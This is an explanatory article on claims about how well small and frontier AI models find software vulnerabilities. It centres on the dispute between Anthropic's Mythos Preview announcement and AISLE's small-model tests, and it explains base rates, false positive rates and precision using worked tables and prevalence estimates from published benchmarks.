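# Base rates and screening cascades in claims about what weak AI models can find in software

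## What was claimed about cheap models, and what is in dispute?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owners never meant to allow, such as crash, leak data or hand over control of the machine. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now help look for these flaws. People disagree about how well small, cheap models do this, and much of the disagreement concerns a problem familiar from medical screening. A test that detects every case of a rare disease may still be a poor way to find it if the test also flags healthy people.

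A codebase is all the source code for a project. Programmers divide it into functions, blocks that each do one job, and a large codebase can hold many thousands of them. A zero-day is a previously unknown vulnerability. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, and building one can be much harder than spotting the flaw. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies their entry in a public catalogue, so people who hunt for flaws often measure their success by counting CVEs.

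A language model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and they largely determine what the model costs to run. GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that comes up throughout this debate, has about 20 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. "Weak model" here means a small or cheap model, often with open weights, that is much less capable than the strongest of its time. "Frontier model" means one of the most capable at a given date.

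### The announcement and the reply

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years.

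Carlini and colleagues gave the model a whole project and a general request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely each was to contain one, and separate copies then searched different files, starting with the highest ranked. For OpenBSD this took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed.

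Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security, in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, listed major technology, security and financial firms, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software among the partners. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and he quoted its statement that it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders a head start before comparable models spread. Outsiders had little evidence to check. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a handful.

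AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, replied almost at once with *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post it dates to 8 April. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, had isolated the relevant code for vulnerabilities from Anthropic's showcase and given it to small, cheap models, most with open weights. He wrote that they "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight models flagged the flaw in a function from FreeBSD, another free operating system, though only one worked out the OpenBSD flaw in full. Fort concluded that the "moat" in AI security, the advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, is the system around the model and the expertise built into that system.

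The objection also came quickly. Under a forum post titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter pointed to the phrase about isolating the relevant code, and compared a needle in a haystack with a needle and two pieces of straw. Someone had already done the searching before the small models were given any code. AISLE's first test measured recognition, which means correctly flagging a piece of code as flawed when someone else has chosen the piece. Anthropic's announcement was about discovery, which means finding an unknown flaw in a large body of code without being told where it is.

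### From recognition to policy in four steps

The argument that many readers took from AISLE's post runs roughly as follows:

1. A weak model flags a known flaw when someone hands it the code that contains the flaw.
2. Therefore a weak model can find such flaws.
3. Therefore cheap discovery is already open to everyone.
4. Therefore restricting a frontier model achieves little.

Base rates matter in moving from the first step to the second. The original test contained only flawed code, so it could measure only how often a model flags flawed code. A program that labelled every input "vulnerable" would have earned a perfect score. The vast majority of functions in real codebases are sound, and a model's behaviour on those determines how many alarms a search produces and how many are worth investigating. Step 2 therefore also requires knowing how often the model flags sound code and what share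 of the code it examines is flawed, which is called the prevalence, or base rate.

AISLE's post of 8 April contained neither number for code like Anthropic's examples. It included one harmless snippet that looks dangerous, taken from a standard set of exercises, and many models of all sizes misjudged it. A reader, Chase Brower, ran a more direct test. He gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort, who had written that a tool that flags everything is useless at scale, called this a very fair test. He ran it on his other models and added the result on 9 April. Most of them made the same mistake.

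Fort also responds to the haystack objection by arguing that the early stages of a well-designed system pick out suspicious code, so the small model judges something much like the excerpts in his test. This is plausible, and Anthropic's ranking of files is a rough version of the same idea. But a targeting stage that does not know where the flaws are will pass along many sound functions with the few flawed ones, and the small model still has to tell them apart. Narrowing raises the share of flawed code, but the size of that increase has to be measured, and it can't be measured using excerpts that someone chose because they contain a flaw.

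Step 3 is a stronger claim than step 2. Whether discovery is "cheap" depends on the labour of checking alarms as well as the price of tokens. "Everyone" is also hard to reconcile with Fort's own thesis. If the advantage lies in a system that experts spent a year building, people without such a system can't make discoveries for the price of running a small model.

Step 4 could fail even if the other three held, because Anthropic's case for restriction relied heavily on exploits. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship, had built two in several hundred attempts. Fort asked his models to reason about exploitation but did not have them build any exploits. A delay of a few months may also be worth having. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that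 the leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare, but cautions that it does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

Step 4 could also be right for reasons unrelated to weak models. In a May essay on his blog, Schneier on Security (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already generally available and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos. If a rival frontier model is generally available, holding one back protects less, whatever small models can do. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, the security vendor Vidoc Security similarly argued against the case for gated access, based on tests with GPT-5.4 and Claude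 Opus 4.6, which were public but not weak.

### What Fort claimed and what others made of it

Fort acknowledged that his first test gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with hints about what to consider, rather than having them search whole repositories autonomously. The models could not run code or use tools. He called their performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He did not claim that open models could discover the FreeBSD flaw and turn it into an attack unaided, and he accepted that Mythos was almost certainly very capable.

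Fort also makes much larger claims in the same post. He writes that "discovery-grade AI cybersecurity capabilities are broadly accessible with current models", and he recommends deploying cheap models across entire codebases so that coverage makes up for their lower intelligence. Elsewhere he says that much of the work is accessible "once a good system has narrowed the search", a condition that keeps the claim close to what he tested. The claim without that condition needs evidence about sound code, which the first test did not collect, and sound code outnumbers flawed code most heavily when models scan everything.

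Commentators mostly repeated the stronger version of the claim. On 13 April, Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Schneier on Security) that AISLE "was able to replicate the vulnerabilities that Anthropic found" with older, cheaper, public models. Four days later, he and David Lie wrote more cautiously that AISLE had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes". By May, he wrote that the company had "reproduced Anthropic's published results". Those results were discoveries made in whole projects, while the models Fort used had reproduced parts of the analysis of two of those discoveries.

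In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Lie complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos had wrongly flagged code, and that without this rate no one could tell whether the showcased successes were representative. Readers need the same rate for the small models.

Press coverage had a similar gap between headline and text. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said that small open models "hunt" the same bugs. The article correctly explained that Fort had supplied code snippets, and it reported the false alarms on the repaired function. Someone who read only the headline would have thought step 2 was an established fact.

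### Who gains from which answer

Nearly everyone who has produced evidence in this dispute sells something that the evidence bears on. AISLE sells a system that can run on models from different makers, and Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model. (AISLE lists Anthropic among his former research employers.) Anthropic sells models, and its announcement presented a model as the breakthrough. Semgrep, which ran its own test of whether models could find the same flaws with less help, sells code-scanning tools.

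Some have also questioned Anthropic's motives for the restriction. Schneier suggested in May that the company was taking credit for a restriction it needed anyway, because Mythos was expensive to run. The Decoder cited a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

These interests don't make any measurement wrong, and both main parties gave outsiders some means of checking. AISLE published the full transcripts of its tests, which is partly why readers could find fault with them so quickly. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings it could not yet disclose, so that anyone can later confirm that it had them in April. The interests do help explain why Anthropic led with its successes and AISLE led with a test on which every model scored full marks.

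### Where things stand in December 2026

The models in the April comparison are now out of date. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable, a Mythos-class model, to the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Government directives later forced the company to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models temporarily (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with Fable 5.2 open to all users under strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations must still apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

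Weak models have also improved, and AISLE now makes a bolder claim. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that the company's complete system matches Mythos at discovering zero-days while using widely available models. Confirmed findings in real projects can test that claim directly. The April experiment cannot test it, even with newer models, because a high score on code chosen because it contains a flaw does not show how the same model behaves on the sound code around it.

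## Why are most alarms false when the thing sought is rare?

When a tool checks hundreds of thousands of functions, even a small error rate on sound code can produce far more false alarms than there are flaws to find. Medicine has standard measures for this problem, and they apply to software with little change.

### The measures and how they fit together

Take an invented codebase of 1,000,000 functions, of which 100 contain a flaw. A model examines every function. It flags 90 of the 100 flawed functions, and it also flags 1% of the sound ones. Medical researchers lay out results like these in a two-by-two table, as in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on judging diagnostic tests:

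| | Flawed functions | Sound functions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 90 (true alarms) | b = 9,999 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | c = 10 (missed flaws) | d = 989,901 (correctly left alone) |

Six measures follow from the four cells:

- Prevalence, the share of functions that are flawed, is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), or 0.01%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of flawed functions that the model flags: a / (a + c), or 90%.
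- Specificity is the share of sound functions that the model leaves unflagged: d / (b + d), or 99%.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound functions that the model wrongly flags: b / (b + d), or 1%. It equals one minus specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are flawed: a / (a + b), or 0.9%. Doctors call it positive predictive value.
- The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which here is 90.

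So a model with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises about 10,000 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. Sensitivity is calculated only from flawed functions and specificity only from sound ones, so neither reflects how common flaws are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that researchers generally consider both stable for a given test, while precision changes with prevalence.

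The formula for precision shows how. Among N functions, N × prevalence are flawed, and the model flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − prevalence) are sound, and the model flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms. N cancels out, which leaves:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

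This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. There is a shorter version that uses odds, meaning the number of flawed functions for each sound one. Dividing the true alarms by the false alarms gives:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

In the invented codebase, the odds before a flag are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives odds after a flag of 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) teaches eye doctors to do the same calculation for individual patients.

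The odds version is useful for reading published experiments because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the share of the test set that is flawed. A researcher can measure the ratio on a set where half the functions are flawed, and a reader can apply it to a codebase where one function in 10,000 is flawed. This works only if the sound code in the experiment resembles the sound code in the search, which it often doesn't.

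### How low the false positive rate has to go

The next table keeps the invented codebase and the 90% sensitivity, and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% | 9 |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 900 |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 9,000 |
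| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% | 90,000 |

If one in 10,000 items is flawed and the false positive rate is 10%, a reviewer would go through about 1,100 false alarms for each real flaw. Half the alarms are real when sensitivity × prevalence equals false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). If flaws are rare and the test catches most of them, sensitivity and (1 − prevalence) are both close to one, so the false positive rate has to fall to about the prevalence before half the alarms are real. If flaws were ten times as common, the false positive rate could be ten times as high, so it is important to measure prevalence in real projects.

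Raising sensitivity improves precision much less than lowering the false positive rate does. At a false positive rate of 1%, going from 90% to 100% sensitivity raises precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Keeping sensitivity at 90% and halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision, to 1.8%.

Common summary scores hide all this. Accuracy is the share of all functions that a model classifies correctly, and a program that never flagged anything in the invented codebase would score 99.99%. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to accuracy in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Their test set contains 695 flawed functions and 25,216 sound ones, so a program that never raised an alarm would score 97.3%. None of the five open models they trained for the task, all now long out of date, scored higher.

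Ding and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the share of flaws a detector misses when its false positive rate is capped at a low level, which they set at 0.5%. That cap is strict for a benchmark but still loose for searching the invented codebase, where it would allow about 5,000 false alarms alongside at most 100 real ones.

### Why sensitivity alone carries no information

A program that flags every function has a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a flag doesn't change the odds. A program that flags half of all functions at random also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because both rates are about 50%. Anyone can reach any sensitivity without looking at the code by flagging that share of functions at random.

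A test set of only flawed code, like AISLE's first one, can't expose such a program. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports this limit in its own test, where accuracy equaled recall and precision was 1.0 "by construction" for every model.

The problem also affects systems with high recall. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combined four AI agents and raised an alarm whenever the security agent or the correctness agent objected. On a set of 100 flawed Python samples and 102 repaired ones, it reached 82.7% recall, higher than any earlier system in the comparison, but it also flagged 85.0% of the repaired samples. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.97, which means that an alarm slightly lowered the probability that a sample was flawed, from the base rate of 49.5% to a precision of 48.8%.

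Rajan calls the 85% figure the main constraint on using the system. He still considers the false alarms acceptable in security audits, since a missed flaw can lead to a breach and a false alarm only takes up an engineer's time. That argument would be fair if flagged code were more likely than other code to contain flaws. At a likelihood ratio of 1, a reviewer who works through the flagged code finds flaws no faster than one who picks samples at random.

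A larger comparison suggests that this result was not a fluke. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave 68 models pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable function and the same function after its fix. Three models flagged every function. On the 1,000 pairs in the main test set, the paper's counts give these rates for four of the models:

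| Model | Flawed versions flagged | Patched versions flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 78% | 57% | 1.4 |
| opus-4.8 | 71% | 55% | 1.3 |
| qwen3-8b (a small open model) | 65% | 56% | 1.2 |
| gpt-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 1.1 |

Of these models, gpt-5.2 has the highest sensitivity and the highest F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall. But its F1 of 0.672 is barely above the 0.67 that a program would get on a balanced set by flagging everything.

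These ratios are probably too pessimistic for a search of ordinary code. A freshly patched function is among the hardest sound code to recognize as sound, because it differs from the flawed version by only a few lines and still contains whatever looked dangerous. Models may flag an average function much less often, but that false positive rate has to be measured separately. It would have to be lower by a very large factor for most alarms to be real, since a likelihood ratio of 1.4 improves odds of 1 to 9,999 only to about 1 to 7,200.

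### From intrusion alarms to AI bug reports

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Intrusion detection systems monitor a computer network and raise an alarm when activity looks like an attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of these systems more than missed attacks do. He took the idea from Robert Matthews, who had applied it to rain and earthquake forecasts.

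Axelsson starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result Axelsson admits surprised him. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is and guessing something near 99%.

He then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. If the system caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure would be 58%. If the false alarm rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection.

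An alarm is useful only if someone responds to it, so the argument also depends on how people react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so in the August 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. He read them as showing that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Two real alarms among a hundred false ones would then go unread, even though one person could check them all in a day.

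He also describes the fallacy in reverse. When a system raises no alarm, everything is almost certainly fine, but only because problems are rare. In the invented codebase, 99.99% of the functions that a useless test didn't flag would be sound.

Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that people should judge its false alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close. He had assumed his base rates, however, and wrote that proving such systems could never meet the requirement would take as much work as proving they could.

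A quarter of a century later, Dolan-Gavitt used the same medical example, with the same numbers, to explain why AI models produce so many bogus vulnerability reports. He gave the talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, at the 2025 Black Hat security conference for XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for security testing. He argued that a test for something very rare has to be extremely accurate or nearly all its positive results will be false, and that vulnerabilities are rare.

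Dolan-Gavitt said that false reports don't disappear when models can run commands and check their suspicions. He showed an agent that had read a file on its own machine and reported it as a break-in. Asking a model whether a reported flaw was real didn't solve the problem either, because models approved far too many reports. He instead had the agent supply evidence and let ordinary, non-AI code check it. In terms of the formula, this is an attempt to lower the false positive rate towards the prevalence.

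His slides contain no measured prevalence and no measured false positive rate for any model, so they support the claim that the false positive rate must be very low but don't show how far models are from that level. XBOW's approach is also built around the solution he recommends. He did say that the verdict on models checking their own work might change, noting that Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that verified their own solutions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so although the arithmetic still holds, applying it to today's models requires current error rates.

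### Where the simple formula breaks down

Real tools' sensitivity and false positive rates vary across code, though the formula assumes that a model has one of each for all code. Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues (2004), in *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking*, studied reports from hand-written bug checkers on two large systems, one of them the Linux kernel. In Linux, 65% of all reports were real bugs, but this rose to 91% when another report in the same function was real. False alarms also clustered, since a coding habit that triggers one will usually trigger another nearby. Overall, 35% of reports were false, compared with 78% when another report in the same function was false.

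Language models' errors also seem to cluster. For 64 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, the flawed and patched versions of a function got the same verdict more often than expected by chance. These models were mostly responding to the code the two versions share. Precision calculated from average rates can still be right for a whole codebase, but it may be far too high for one directory and far too low for another. Clustering also means a second, similar model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

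The choice of what to count also causes problems. Axelsson acknowledged that his results depended on treating ten log records as one event. For software, the usual unit is the function. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, argue that labeling a single function flawed or sound is often meaningless, because that depends on the code that calls it. When they checked a sample of their system's findings by hand, 13 were false. In ten of those, the model had described a real danger that code elsewhere in the program prevented.

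The formula also assumes a yes-or-no answer. Parikh and colleagues make the same complaint about medicine, where diseases come in degrees but a cutoff makes each result positive or negative. Forcing an answer can discard information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on their models' internal activations to identify the flawed version in each pair. On pairs of similar length, it was typically right 78% of the time. Written verdicts, which they scored the same way for six models, were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The classifier relied mainly on signs of code that a patch had added, so it isn't a working detector, but it does show that a model can hold some relevant information and still give a poor verdict.

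### What a reviewer gains and loses by reading only the top of the list

Many scanners score, or at least rank, their findings and leave people to decide how far down the list to read. Kremenek and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which the tool sorts its reports and a programmer reads from the top until too many turn out to be false. The review *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) describes newer work in which language models help to put the most valuable alarms first.

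Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model also ranked its 10,089 alarms, and 50 of the 90 real ones landed in the first 500. A reviewer who read 500 alarms in random order would find four or five flaws on average. With the ranking, the reviewer finds 50, and one alarm in ten is real instead of one in 112. But the reviewer now misses half the flaws in the codebase. Ten never raised an alarm, and 40 are among the 9,589 unread alarms, of which only about one in 240 is real.

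The formula still applies when alarms are ranked. Reading only the first 500 alarms is equivalent to using a stricter test with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.045%. Each stopping point has its own pair of rates, and researchers often plot all the pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve can mislead in the same way as a single pair. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) constructed a dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100 on which a detector's ROC curve looks excellent, but its precision is too low for many security uses.

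Ranking also can't help if the scores contain no information. Rajan tried a stricter rule that weighed the agents' votes instead of letting one objection decide. False alarms fell from 85.0% to 35.3% of repaired samples, but recall also fell, from 82.7% to 37.7%. The likelihood ratio rose only from 0.97 to 1.07, so the system raised fewer alarms but was little better at telling flawed code from sound code.

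Kremenek and colleagues re-sorted the remaining reports each time a programmer judged one, using the tendency of true and false reports to cluster, and improved on random order by a factor of two to eight. Liu and Böhme tested what reviewers miss when they stop early. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 functions with known vulnerabilities, which produced 310 findings, about six per function. They then counted how many of the 50 known vulnerabilities a reviewer would find by reading only the first few findings for each function.

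| Findings read per function | Known flaws found | Findings read per known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 23 of 50 (46%) | 2.2 |
| First two | 34 of 50 (68%) | 2.9 |
| First three | 36 of 50 (72%) | 4.1 |
| All | 39 of 50 (78%) | 7.9 |

A reviewer who reads only the first finding does almost three quarters less work per flaw but misses 16 of the 39 flaws that a full reading would reveal. The second finding is well worth reading. The findings after the third make up more than half of the total and reveal three more flaws.

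The right-hand column overstates the waste, because 14 of the 27 first findings that did not match the known flaw were other real vulnerabilities. The model also wasn't asked to list its most likely findings first, so a deliberate ranking might do better.

The bigger limitation for searching a whole codebase is that all 50 functions were flawed. A reviewer can quickly read one finding per function when there are only 50 functions. If the model reported at least one finding for every function in the invented codebase, the same rule would leave the reviewer with a million findings to read. The model would have to rank findings across functions and place those from the 999,900 sound functions lower on the list. Measuring whether it can do this requires a test set that includes sound functions.

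## How rare are vulnerabilities in real code?

The invented codebase in the last section had one flawed function in 10,000. No single measured figure can replace that number, because the rate in real code depends on the unit of counting (lines, functions, files or entry points), which flaws count, and how thoroughly people have already searched the code.

### Units, definitions and history

Suppose one function in 600 is flawed and each file holds 20 functions (both numbers are invented). If no two flaws share a file, one file in 30 is flawed. Prevalence is 20 times higher among files than among functions, even though the code is the same. A test applied to whole files therefore starts from a higher base rate, although each file contains more code to check.

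Ding and colleagues note that some flaws, such as race conditions, which depend on the timing of events, can span several functions. They also compared the labels in seven older datasets and found that in six of them, only 24% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable were actually vulnerable. Their own dataset is cleaner, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones, a ratio of 1 in 34. But they collected the data from code changes that fixed vulnerabilities, so this ratio isn't an estimate of how common flaws are in ordinary projects.

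The definition of a flaw matters even more than the unit. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, or 6.6 per million lines of code. They compared this with a rule of thumb that well-written code has 3 to 6 defects of any kind per thousand lines, which is several hundred times as many. Geer (2019), a security researcher, describes one school of thought that treats every bug as a vulnerability until proven otherwise, and another that holds that only a small fraction of bugs matter for security. He sides with the second for his own estimates and cites a figure from the code-scanning company Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, which is 15 times the OpenBSD density.

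Some of that gap probably exists because OpenBSD's developers had audited their code extensively before the study period began and had repaired many vulnerabilities without reporting them. Reported counts also depend on where people look, so a low count can mean that code is sound or that few people have examined it. Within OpenBSD, the code added in version 2.4 had the highest density of reported vulnerabilities, at 33 per million lines. That release added important security software, and Ozment and Schechter suggest that it may have drawn extra attention from vulnerability hunters.

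### A count of functions in the Windows kernel

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the best public count of vulnerable functions. Its benchmark, DeepBinary, covers 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Seven AI models searched the components without hints, and the researchers accepted only flaws whose crashes they could reproduce. The accepted reports traced back to 154 of the 90,705 functions.

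| Components | Functions | Functions with a located flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that read disk images | 12,684 | 105 | 1 in 121 |
| The other nine | 78,021 | 49 | 1 in 1,592 |
| All twelve | 90,705 | 154 | 1 in 589 |

The count includes any kernel crash that an ordinary user could trigger under default settings, and many of these are minor. Only 64 of the 248 accepted findings belonged to the two most serious classes, which let an attacker run code remotely or gain higher privileges. Different models sometimes reported the same flaw, so those 64 findings involve at most 64 functions, or about 1 in 1,400.

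Such flaws occur in these components at a rate of at least 1 in 589. On average, each model opened only 9% to 27% of a component's functions. The strongest model was still finding flaws when its budget ran out, and 43 of its 116 findings came in the final third. Kim and colleagues ran that model again with other tools and found 76 previously unknown defects that no model had reported in the main comparison.

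In the nine months after the release of the Windows version they tested, Microsoft's updates fixed at least 228 vulnerabilities in these components. These fixes provide a partial list of the real vulnerabilities to compare with the models' findings. The seven models had found 58 of the vulnerabilities on that list.

That overlap allows a rough estimate of the total. Geer (2015) proposed in *The Undiscovered* that security researchers borrow a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. A biologist catches some frogs, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the marked frogs turn up in the second batch, that batch probably holds about a quarter of all the frogs. Here, the flaws Microsoft fixed correspond to the marked frogs, and the models found about a quarter of them. If the models also found a quarter of the other flaws, the components contain roughly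 600 flawed functions, or 1 in 150.

This calculation is crude because it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Flaws that are easy for Microsoft's sources to find are probably easy for models too, which would make 600 too low. But the models also reported many minor crashes that Microsoft may be slow to fix, and if the models find those more easily than the marked flaws, 600 is too high. A range from 1 in 150 to 1 in 589 seems reasonable for these components if every reproducible crash counts.

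Neither figure applies to other software. Kim and colleagues say their counts describe only Windows, and even within Windows the rate was 13 times higher in the disk-image components than in the others. They chose components that handle files, system calls and network traffic from untrusted sources, where flaws are more likely to matter. Another kernel, or a calendar application written in a language that prevents most memory errors, could have a very different rate.

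### Why Anthropic's entry points give a yield

Anthropic's announcement contains a figure that looks like a much higher prevalence. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) in about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers, or about one for every 12 entry points.

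This figure isn't comparable with the Windows count, partly because it counts entry points, and a single entry point can lead into a lot of code. If each one led to 100 functions of its own (an invented number), 595 crashes would be about one per 1,200 functions.

The figure also depends on the model. On the same entry points, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in those two tiers. The code contained the same number of flaws, but the yield, meaning the number of flaws that a particular model finds with a particular amount of effort, more than doubled. Like the Windows count, a yield gives a minimum for prevalence, since an entry point where one run found nothing may still lead to a flaw.

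In this experiment too, the rate depends on severity. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets, or about 1 in 700 entry points. Someone could quote a rate of 1 in 12 or 1 in 700, depending on what they count as a vulnerability.

### What balanced test scores mean at 1 in 589

Most of the tests in this debate use sets in which about half the code is flawed, so a reader has to recalculate the reported precision for code where flaws are rare.

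In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and reported results for seven of them on 150 samples of C, Java and Python code, 78 flawed and 72 sound. The best model flagged 66 of the flawed samples and 7 of the sound ones, for a sensitivity of 84.6%, a false positive rate of 9.7% and a precision of 90.4%.

With the same two rates, a scan of the 90,705 Windows functions would flag about 130 of the 154 known flawed functions and about 8,800 others. Precision would fall from 90% to 1.5%. Some of those 8,800 would contain flaws nobody has found yet, but even at a prevalence of 1 in 150, precision would be about 5.5%. At the known prevalence of 1 in 589, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.14%, roughly one seventieth of the measured rate, for half the alarms to be real.

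The test is also too small to show a rate that low. With 7 false alarms in 72 sound samples, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. If 1 in 589 functions is vulnerable, that range puts precision between about 0.8% and 3%. Even no false alarms in 72 samples would be compatible with a false positive rate of 4%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 in 589 would take about 1,800 sound functions without a false alarm.

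Dahiya and colleagues have an interest in the ranking because the winning model is their own, made by further training an open model with 80 billion parameters. They also argue that security needs specialized models more than larger general ones. If that interest has inflated the winning model's scores, the converted figure of 1.5% is too generous.

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports a much larger balanced test of 12 models on 9,695 scored samples. When the researchers asked only for a verdict, the models missed at most about 5% of the flawed samples but flagged 41% to 99% of the safe ones. When the researchers also asked for proof that an attack would work, the models raised far fewer false alarms but missed 7% to 44% of the flawed samples.

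The table below converts some of the scores from both tests. About 52% of the samples in each test were flawed. The AWS figure is calculated from the published accuracy and error rates.

| Model | Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision on the test | Precision at 1 in 589 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | Dahiya and colleagues | 85% | 10% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Codex 5.3 | Dahiya and colleagues | 82% | 15% | 85% | 0.9% |
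| Sonnet 4.6 | Dahiya and colleagues | 92% | 43% | 70% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, proof demanded | AWS | 66% | 10% | 88% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, proof demanded | AWS | 56% | 10% | 85% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof demanded | AWS | 83% | 25% | 78% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, verdict only | AWS | 99% | 93% | 54% | 0.2% |

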